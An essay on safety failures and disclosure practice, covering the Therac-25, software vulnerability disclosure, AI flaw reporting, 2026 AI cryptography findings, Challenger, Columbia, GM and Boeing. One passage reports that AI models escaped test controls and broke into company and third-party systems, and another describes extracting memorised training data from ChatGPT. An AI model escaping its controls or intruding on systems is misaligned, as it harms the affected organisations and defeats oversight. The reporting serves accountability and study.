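The Therac-25, which treated cancer with radiation under the control of a computer, gave six patients massive overdoses in accidents that began in June 1985 and ended in January 1987. At least three of the patients died of the effects. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), owned by the Canadian government, had installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. No public body investigated the accidents as a whole, so Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

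### A fault that depended on typing speed

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe strength, and deep tumours with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a metal target. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam but absorbed so much of it that the electron beam had to be about 100 times stronger in X-ray mode. A turntable swung the equipment for each treatment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the electron position, there was no target or filter between the beam and the patient.

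The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of them off the Therac-25 and relied on its software, which one programmer had written over several years.

After an operator typed in a treatment, the program took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. It should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout, but a programming mistake made it stop checking after the first magnet. If an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and finished within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray strength, and the screen showed the corrected prescription. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first.

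On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, made this correction. Leveson describes what followed in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. Such stops were routine, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she could not tell that the patient was trying to get off the table. He had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the overdose.

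AECL had been saying for months that the machine could not overdose a patient. After the first accident, in Georgia, the hospital physicist Tim Still asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose in January 1986, the company replied that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it had known about an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, since the previous July. In Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly repeated that an overdose was impossible, and the company suggested that the patient had suffered an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

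Four days later the same operator corrected the same slip for another patient, and "Malfunction 54" came up again. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked with the operator, who remembered what she had typed. They repeated the entry until they could produce the message at will. It appeared only when she made the correction quickly. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the message until Hager told them how fast to type.

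The company's confidence came partly from a 1983 safety analysis, which left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The analysts still put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the number. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then admitted under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Thousands of hours of ordinary typing might never include the one quick correction that triggers the fault, which is Coral's point about random testing.

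After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they blamed a small switch that sensed the turntable's position and redesigned that part of the machine. The company then told users that the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although the part may have had nothing to do with the injury.

### Why one repair was not enough

In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable. On 8 November, before four of the six overdoses, Canada's radiation protection bureau wrote to AECL to ask for additional hardware interlocks.

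After Hager reproduced the fault, AECL wrote to its users in April 1986, telling them to disable the key that operators used for corrections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not explain the danger. On 2 May it declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan. AECL sent the first version in June, and the FDA kept asking for more. The hospitals' physicists formed a users' group, which met three times while AECL and the FDA negotiated the plan, and questioned the company directly.

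In January 1987, while AECL and the FDA were still exchanging drafts, a second patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different programming mistake, which the repair of the Tyler fault had not corrected. The program kept a counter that returned to zero on every 256th count. When the counter was at zero, the program skipped its check of the turntable's position, so an operator who pressed a button at that instant could turn on the beam with the turntable in the wrong place. In February the FDA and its Canadian counterpart told hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, a restriction they kept until August.

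AECL revised its plan five times. The final version corrected many software faults and added a turntable sensor and a circuit that could shut off the beam without relying on the program. Experience with the Therac-20 suggests that the hardware mattered most. Its software contained the same data-entry fault, and a physicist in Chicago found that students' typing mistakes kept blowing the machine's fuses. The fault injured nobody on the Therac-20 because the interlocks cut the power.

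Leveson and Turner argue that fixing bugs one at a time cannot make such a machine safe, because any complex program will probably have more. They add that careful coding would not be enough either, because most computer-related accidents happen when a program correctly implements mistaken requirements.

Hager could find the fault because he had access to the machine, its operator and two injured patients. He could also turn to a regulator with the power to declare the product defective. People who found security flaws in ordinary software during the same years had no such regulator, and many of them made the flaws public instead.

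### The case for publishing and the case against

Locksmiths had argued in the 1850s about whether to disclose faults in locks. The American lock maker Alfred Hobbs picked two of Britain's most trusted locks in London in 1851. Some people complained that he was teaching burglars, but according to an 1853 book based on his papers, rogues "know already much more than we can teach them".

In November 1988 a program written by a graduate student spread across the early Internet and disabled thousands of computers. The US government responded by funding a coordination centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found a flaw could report it to CERT, which told the software's maker privately and generally published nothing until a repair was ready, so the maker had no reason to hurry. Researchers complained that companies left reports unanswered for months or dismissed the flaws as theoretical.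 In 1993 some of them started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a flaw, often with a program that demonstrated it. This practice is called full disclosure. L0pht, a group of Boston hackers, adopted the slogan "Making the theoretical practical" after Microsoft dismissed a flaw as theoretical.

Full disclosure of a flaw lets customers protect themselves and embarrasses the maker into acting, but it also shows attackers where the flaw is. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called it "information anarchy" and blamed it for that year's worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. The worst of them, Code Red, infected about 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours. But the company that found the flaw had told Microsoft first, and announced it on the day Microsoft released a repair, a month before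 the worm spread. The victims had not installed the repair. Even without an announcement, attackers could have compared the old and new versions of the program to see what had changed.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 is better evidence for Culp's case. Slammer reached most of the vulnerable computers on the Internet within ten minutes and put thousands of cash machines out of action. Its author used a demonstration program that the researcher David Litchfield had presented the summer before. Litchfield acknowledged this and questioned whether he should keep publishing such code. Here too, Microsoft had already released a repair, six months earlier, but the working example probably saved the worm's author some effort.

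Most researchers settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes later, usually after a set deadline. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in October 2000. Some companies still fought publication. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from a security firm to give a talk on a flaw in Cisco's routers, which carry much of the Internet's traffic. Cisco had repaired the flaw without telling customers how serious it was. Cisco had workers cut Lynn's slides out of the printed conference book, then took him to court.

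### What Microsoft changed after 2002

By the end of 2001 Microsoft was losing customers' trust. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, had recommended that businesses hit by both the Code Red and Nimda worms look for a replacement for Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, wrote to all employees that they should choose security over new features when they had to pick one.

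After the memo, Microsoft stopped most new work on Windows in February and March and had about 8,500 people take security training and search the existing code for flaws. Microsoft estimated that this cost about $100 million, and the next version of Windows for servers came out later than planned. From 2004, it required designers of its major products to list the ways someone might attack a product before they built it. A separate security team then reviewed the finished product and could delay its release. A 2004 update to Windows XP also turned on the firewall by default, which blocked many attacks on flaws that nobody had found yet.

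Published flaw counts fell, according to Microsoft's own figures.

| Product | Period counted | Flaws made public |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP (2001) | First year | 119 |
| Windows Vista (2007) | First year | 66 |
| SQL Server 2000 | First three years | 34 |
| SQL Server 2005 | First three years | 3 |

The comparison comes from an interested party, and a count of published flaws depends on how hard people look. More people were probably looking in 2007 than in 2001, which makes the fall more impressive. The two-month search missed important flaws. In August 2003 the Blaster worm used one that was also present in the new server version, the first released after the search. Microsoft is still a strong counterexample to Coral's view that people who need prompting cannot do security at all, because it learned a good deal about security after outsiders had made neglecting it bad for business.

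In 2023 a group working for the Chinese state read mailboxes at 22 organisations through Microsoft's online mail service. The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft had drifted away from the priorities in Gates's memo. Microsoft had also left an inaccurate account of how the intrusion happened on its website for months, and corrected it only after the board asked about it repeatedly. In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that in any conflict between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security", which was nearly the same order Gates had given twenty-two years before.

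### What deadlines do to repair times

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues measured how making a flaw public affected when the software's maker released a repair. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to find when makers learned of several hundred flaws, when the flaws became public and when repairs came out. For each day that a flaw remained unrepaired, they estimated the chance that the maker would release a repair that day. They then compared this chance before and after the flaw became public, allowing for the flaw's severity and the type of maker.

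Publishing a flaw raised the daily chance of a repair to nearly two and a half times its previous level. For example, an increase from 1% to 2.5% would cut the median repair time from about 69 days to about 27. Makers of open-source software fixed flaws faster than companies that kept their code secret, and both fixed serious flaws faster than minor ones.

The result is somewhat weaker because these flaws were not published at random. A researcher might publish a flaw because attacks have already begun, and the attacks would hurry the maker anyway. Arora's team found much the same effect in a second data set, but it had the same problem.

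Arora also worked on a study, published in 2006, that used decoy computers to record attacks. When a software maker released a repair for a previously secret flaw, attacks on that flaw jumped and later died down. Attackers apparently learned where the flaw was from the repair itself, so a maker can't protect customers who are slow to install it for long by keeping quiet about its purpose. In a theoretical paper published in 2008, Arora and two colleagues argued that makers left to themselves will repair flaws too late, because most of the losses fall on customers. In their model, a disclosure deadline is usually better than either immediate publication or permanent secrecy.

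Google applied this idea on a large scale in 2014, when it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team gives each maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the flaw whether or not it has been fixed. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets 7 days.

In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled repair, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". A few weeks later Project Zero added a 14-day extension for makers about to release a repair. Since 2021 it has also held back technical details for 30 days after a repair that meets the deadline, to give users time to install it.

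Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, and makers repaired 93% of them. The average repair took 67 days in 2019 and 52 in 2021, compared with about 80 a few years earlier. In 2021 only one flaw exceeded both the deadline and the extension. Average repair times over the three years ranged from 25 days for Linux to 109 for Oracle, with Microsoft at 83. Makers who know a deadline is coming seem to organise themselves to meet it. But these figures have no comparison group, and companies probably take more care over a report from Google than over one from a stranger.

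A fix from the original maker may also take months to reach users, because phone companies and others have to build it into their own products first. In July 2025 Project Zero therefore began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. It leaves out anything that would help an attacker find the flaw.

### Disclosure without a referee

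Governments have taken over part of this work. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products containing software to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw.

In the United States, by contrast, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board has not met since, according to CERIAS's *Single Point of Everything; 4 Important Questions*, a November 2026 post from Purdue University's security research centre. When Microsoft's mail and document services failed in dozens of countries in November 2026, no independent American body was available to investigate, so the only American account would come from Microsoft. Microsoft had also released repairs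 for 974 flaws in September, 1,413 in October and 1,093 in November. As CERIAS points out, the people and tools now finding so many flaws did not create them. But no company's staff can assess a thousand repairs a month, so a disclosure deadline that gets the maker to repair a flaw may still leave many customers exposed.

Researchers have proposed similar procedures for flaws in AI models. In 2023 a group that included Google DeepMind staff found a way to make ChatGPT print pieces of its training text, including people's contact details. They told its maker, OpenAI, at the end of August and published 90 days later, as they would have for ordinary software. They warned that the model still holds the memorised text after one method of extraction is blocked. AECL's users had faced much the same problem after the Tyler repair. Coordinated disclosure also spread to harms unrelated to break-ins.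 For example, researchers who audited face-recognition products in 2018 sent the companies their results before publication.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues made three proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws in AI models. Companies would promise not to sue or ban people who tested their models in good faith. A central office, similar to CERT, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, would pass each report to every company likely to be affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. This last proposal seems the most useful, since a researcher who tells only one company may leave others exposed. It is harder to settle what counts as a repair. A model may refuse one wording of a dangerous request and answer another, so a company facing a deadline may add only a narrow block and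 call it a fix.

AI companies have disclosed some of their own failures. CERIAS reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said its models had escaped the controls on a test and broken into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its testing records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations, the first in April. OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to look for a problem it had missed for months.

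### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 AI models also began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Anthropic at first published what it found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

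On 30 November the company published findings about lattices, the mathematics behind many of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. It had first shown the findings privately to several cryptographers. A new group of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released an assessment on the day of publication and found no practical threat to the standards. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) praises this procedure and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Even here waiting did some harm, because the group's website went up a day before its assessment and set off rumours of a catastrophe.

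Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its secrets, told the owners of classified systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once. AI companies had come forward to "responsibly disclose" discoveries affecting cryptography in use, according to the release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). These discoveries were separate from the lattice findings, and the agency did not say what they were. On the same day, it joined two other government offices in saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By the weekend, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) was quoting an official assuring the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

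On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet and had reported them to the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They described their testing as best practice and presented the secrecy as part of acting responsibly.

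A 90-day deadline works by pressing one maker to repair one product. In this case the weakness is in the mathematics, and banks, governments and nearly everyone else must replace their cryptography to fix it, which normally takes years. Publishing the details after 90 days would help attackers long before most users could respond. Supporters of full disclosure in the 1990s would still have called withholding them a return to the old habit of sitting on reports. The companies have also moved the replacement of their own cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which outsiders can eventually check.

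Withholding details of a flaw can also cause harm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that nobody had officially named any affected algorithm, and that the experts who knew were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. System owners could not tell what to replace first. He fears a rushed migration that breaks important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, since an agency that reads other people's messages has a reason to keep such weaknesses secret. No public evidence shows whether it did.

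Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, treats disclosure and research as separate questions, though this dispute often confuses them. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to prepare, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers have long accepted this reasoning about why a method can be trusted.

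Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement but did not mention a pause in their own research. Within two days, a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said that both companies and Google had paused such work at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at any significant finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

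If the sources are right, the government has gone well beyond careful disclosure and is doing what Goldwasser warned against. One source noted that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. A short delay in publishing may give defenders a head start, but a delay in research uses up some of it. The joint statement gave no date for publishing the findings.

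## Engineers overruled by their managers, from 1986

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because it would be too cold. Their managers withdrew the advice about two hours later. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The three engineers BART dismissed in 1972 had struggled to get anyone in authority to listen, but Thiokol's engineers were overruled even though they had NASA's booster managers on the telephone that night.

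### How cold affected the seals

Workers assembled each booster from segments at the launch site. At each joint, the rim of one segment slid into a slot in the next, and two thin rubber O-rings sealed the gap. When the booster ignited, the gas pressure inside bent the metal and widened the gap. At the joint that failed, the gap at the inner ring grew by about 0.029 inches within 0.6 seconds, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. To hold the gas in, the squeezed ring had to spring back as fast as the gap opened, or the gas had to get behind it and push it into place.

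Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In early 1985 the Thiokol engineer Arnie Thompson squeezed a rubber sealing ring between two plates, then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. Thompson's test left out the gas pressure, which helps the ring to seal. The commission later tested rings under pressure and found that tightly squeezed rings did not seal at 25°F and had to reach 55°F before they sealed every time without leaking. It calculated that parts of Challenger's joints were at about 28°F at launch.

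Thiokol and NASA already knew that hot gas was reaching the rings. After the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly found jet-black grease behind the inner ring at two joints, which meant gas had got past it. In July he warned his vice president in writing that a repeat could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a small task force to redesign the seals, and in August Thiokol and NASA told NASA headquarters that the shuttle was safe to fly in the meantime. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the task force.

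That December, NASA asked Thiokol to close problems that had been on its tracking list for more than six months. Brian Russell, a member of the task force, asked for the O-ring problem to be closed, though nobody had fixed it. Asked why, he told the Presidential Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA staff marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, called the closure a clerical error. The closure kept the problem off the list of open items for Challenger's final reviews.

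### The night before the launch

The main telephone conference began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. The forecast temperature at launch was about 26°F. Boisjoly and his colleagues presented their charts, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, but that cold was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might keep NASA from flying until April.

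Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching.

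Lund later testified to the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that a rocket was ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could have proved it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of Challenger's six booster joints held, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

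When the line reopened, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had already given his advice, and he believed that managers had the right to weigh it and decide. The two officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument, because Mulloy and his superior thought they had settled it at their level. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, testified that he would have objected if he had known nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

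### What the temperature data showed

The managers compared only the seven flights on which the rings had suffered damage. The joint temperatures on these flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest flights each had damage at two joints. From these seven flights alone, temperature seems to make little difference.

The undamaged flights change the picture completely.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
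|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between the coldest flights and the rest comes from the same data, but the evidence would still be hard to dismiss.

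In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated what the earlier flights implied for Challenger. They left out one flight whose boosters had sunk and fitted a curve to the other 23:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 t

Here p is the chance that a given one of the six inner rings is damaged, and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. At 60°F, p is about 14%, so on average about one ring would be damaged. At 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger's launch, p is about 82%, so about five would be. After allowing for the chance that gas would get past a damaged ring and that the outer ring would fail too, they estimated the risk of catastrophe as at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

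These estimates are rough because the curve extends 22 degrees below the coldest flight and nobody had seen an outer ring fail. But even 2% is one flight in fifty, so waiting for a warm day would not have made the shuttle safe. NASA's managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 launches. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it retired the fleet in 2011.

Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, blamed the engineers' thirteen charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for all flights. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he wrote that with the right plot "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger" in such cold.

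In a published reply, Boisjoly, Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002) say that the engineers knew the ring temperatures for only two earlier flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data, but he had received none of it. The engineers were also worried about gas leaking past a ring that had not sealed, while Tufte's plot combined this with other damage and mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. In August they had lost the argument for stopping all flights, so they argued only that NASA should not fly in conditions it had never tried.

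The reply clears the engineers of most of Tufte's charge, because they could not plot data they had asked for and not been given. It concedes that their presentation had flaws. Its complaint about mixed temperatures matters less, because the commission's figures are all joint temperatures and show the same pattern. Tufte's claim that a better chart would have stopped the launch is a guess. Going by what Lucas said, a count of the engineers who opposed the launch might have worked just as well.

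### Normalisation of deviance

The commission's account suggested that managers had knowingly gambled to stay on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch as a case of misconduct, but she changed her mind after reading NASA's records, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). For example, the commission had been angry that Mulloy "waived" a formal launch constraint before each of the last six flights. Vaughan found that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that followed an extra review, so Mulloy had been obeying the rules.

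Vaughan also found the same five steps repeated flight after flight. Engineers found unexpected damage and treated it as a warning. NASA formally recorded that the risk had risen. The engineers analysed the damage, and they and their managers agreed to accept the risk. Then the shuttle flew again, and after it returned safely, they treated that amount of damage as normal. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

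The designers had expected no erosion of the rings, but the second shuttle flight wore away 0.053 inches of one. Tests then showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, and later tests raised this limit to 0.125. Mulloy could therefore describe a serious departure from the design as a wide margin of safety. At one stage NASA predicted up to 0.090 inches of erosion against a limit of 0.095, a margin of about 5%.

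The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had drawn up many of the earlier charts that described the risk as acceptable. Vaughan thinks they and their managers had learned to see the O-rings in the same way. Both worked on a programme in which NASA was under pressure to fly often and cheaply, and compromises between cost, schedule and safety were routine. Senior officials had little chance to notice this gradual shift, because a day of argument at the lowest level of review was cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached them.

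She concludes that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of her book on the launch, Allinson (1998) objects that this language hides the people who made the decision. He argues that obeying the rules does not excuse managers who failed to pass on such a warning or to tell the astronauts about it. He also rejects the idea that there was a safety margin, borrowing Feynman's example of a new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The beam is faulty, so the bridge cannot be said to have a safety factor of three.

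Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than a story of reckless managers, because it shows why the engineers signed off too. It explains the last night less well, because by then the people who knew the joint best had stopped treating the damage as normal and were asking NASA to wait. Habit may explain why their request surprised Mulloy and Hardy, but Mason still chose to treat the engineers' objection as one a manager could overrule. He and the others can be responsible for that choice even if they believed the rings would hold.

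### Columbia and the reforms that did not last

After the disaster Thiokol added a third ring, heaters and a metal lip to each joint. The lip kept the gap from opening so far. The joints caused no accident in the remaining 110 flights. NASA also reviewed every critical part of the shuttle, let working engineers attend the higher launch reviews and gave astronauts a say in the final decision. But Boisjoly argued in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that NASA and Thiokol had not adequately rethought their approach to risk.

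In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam weighing less than two pounds broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had been coming off shuttles for years without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers who studied the launch film tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which would have needed the military's help. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, had the request cancelled. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

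The inquiry board later fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about sixteen inches across. It also found that the engineers again had to prove the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to show it was safe.

Outsiders had studied a similar danger long before Columbia was destroyed. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) includes an account by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, whom NASA invited to study the shuttle in 1988, after the Challenger accident. She chose to study the heat-resistant tiles. In 1990 she and Paul Fischbeck estimated that about 15% of the tiles carried about 85% of the risk, and they warned about debris from the fuel tank's insulation. They did not predict the exact failure, because the foam that destroyed Columbia struck a panel on the front edge of the wing, not a tile.

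Vaughan, who worked on the board's staff, asks in *System Effects* why the earlier reforms had not prevented this. The 1986 commission had told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority over all its safety staff. NASA created the office but left the staff at each space centre under that centre's director, and they were still funded by the programmes they were checking. Budget cuts in the 1990s undid other improvements. The safety staff's independence had to be defended in every budget, unlike the redesigned joint, which kept working regardless.

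### NASA's dissent channel

After Columbia, NASA gave engineers a formal way to object. A member of a team can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. In a dissent, the engineer and the manager jointly write down which facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends. The case then goes to the next level of management and can go as high as NASA's administrator. NASA also set up a separate line of senior engineers and safety officials who do not depend on the programme for their funding.

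This procedure would have helped on the night before the Challenger launch, because it doesn't rely on somebody speaking up at the end of a long telephone call. The officials with final authority would have received the engineers' objection in writing. But it can't make those officials agree. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections on record but didn't take them further, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely in July. One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, as the history of the O-rings shows, but this time the official who made the decision had heard the objection and had a plan in case he was wrong.

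### General Motors' list of words

A dissent channel is of little use if employees are afraid to write down what they think. In 2008 General Motors gave its staff a presentation on how to write about safety. It listed 69 words and phrases to avoid, including "deathtrap", "rolling sarcophagus" and "Corvair-like". Staff were supposed to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design", and "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter".

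Some of this is defensible. An engineer who writes "rolling sarcophagus" tells a colleague less than one who describes which part fails and how often, and a lawyer can read the phrase to a jury years later. But "defect" is a legal term. A carmaker that decides it has a safety defect must tell the government within five working days, so an employee who avoids the word may be helping the company avoid that duty.

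The company was then selling cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could switch off the engine, power steering and airbags. Engineers had known since about 2004 that the cars could stall in this way, but they classed it as a matter of customer convenience and so didn't treat it as urgent. For years nobody connected the stalling with airbags that had failed to open. This mistake came before the 2008 presentation, so the list of words can't have caused it, though the list is unlikely to have helped anyone correct it.

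In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars over the switch. A fund it set up accepted claims for 124 deaths. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any. One safety investigator told Valukas he had been reluctant to push hard because he thought the company had forced out his predecessor for doing so.

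In May 2014 General Motors signed an order with NHTSA, the federal car safety agency. The company paid $35 million, then the largest penalty the law allowed, and agreed to change how it reviewed safety problems and to meet the agency every month. NHTSA published the word list at the same time. General Motors also dismissed fifteen employees and started a programme that encouraged staff to report hazards.

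General Motors' employees had been careful about what they wrote because they feared lawsuits, but a lawsuit exposed the switch. The parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in a 2010 crash in Georgia, sued the company. Their engineer compared the switch from her car with a newer one and found that someone had changed the design without changing the part number. The company's investigators had been looking for an explanation for years.

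### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. New software on the aircraft pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor was wrong. A Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing went ahead with the design.

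Some Boeing employees check the company's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so they have to be able to say no to their own employer. Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. Of the respondents, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The public learned of this only because a whistleblower gave the survey to a committee of the House of Representatives. Employees with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but even half of the 39% figure would be alarming among people whose job is to check independently.

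Congress responded in 2020 with a law that ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel started work in early 2023, conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised the group that works for the FAA, which made retaliation harder but not impossible. Employees doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them, and many did not know which to use because Boeing had introduced several since the crashes.

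The review panel had nearly finished its work when the cover over an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet on 5 January 2024. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts that held the cover in place and not put them back, and Boeing had no record of the work.

Reports then rose sharply. Boeing said that submissions to its internal "Speak Up" system in January and February were up about 500% on a year earlier. The FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about the company by May, compared with 11 in the whole of 2023. Boeing's factories can't have become that much worse in a few months, so most of the increase probably came from people who had already seen problems and now thought that someone would listen, or that reporting had become less risky. The low figure for 2023 was therefore not evidence that Boeing had few problems.

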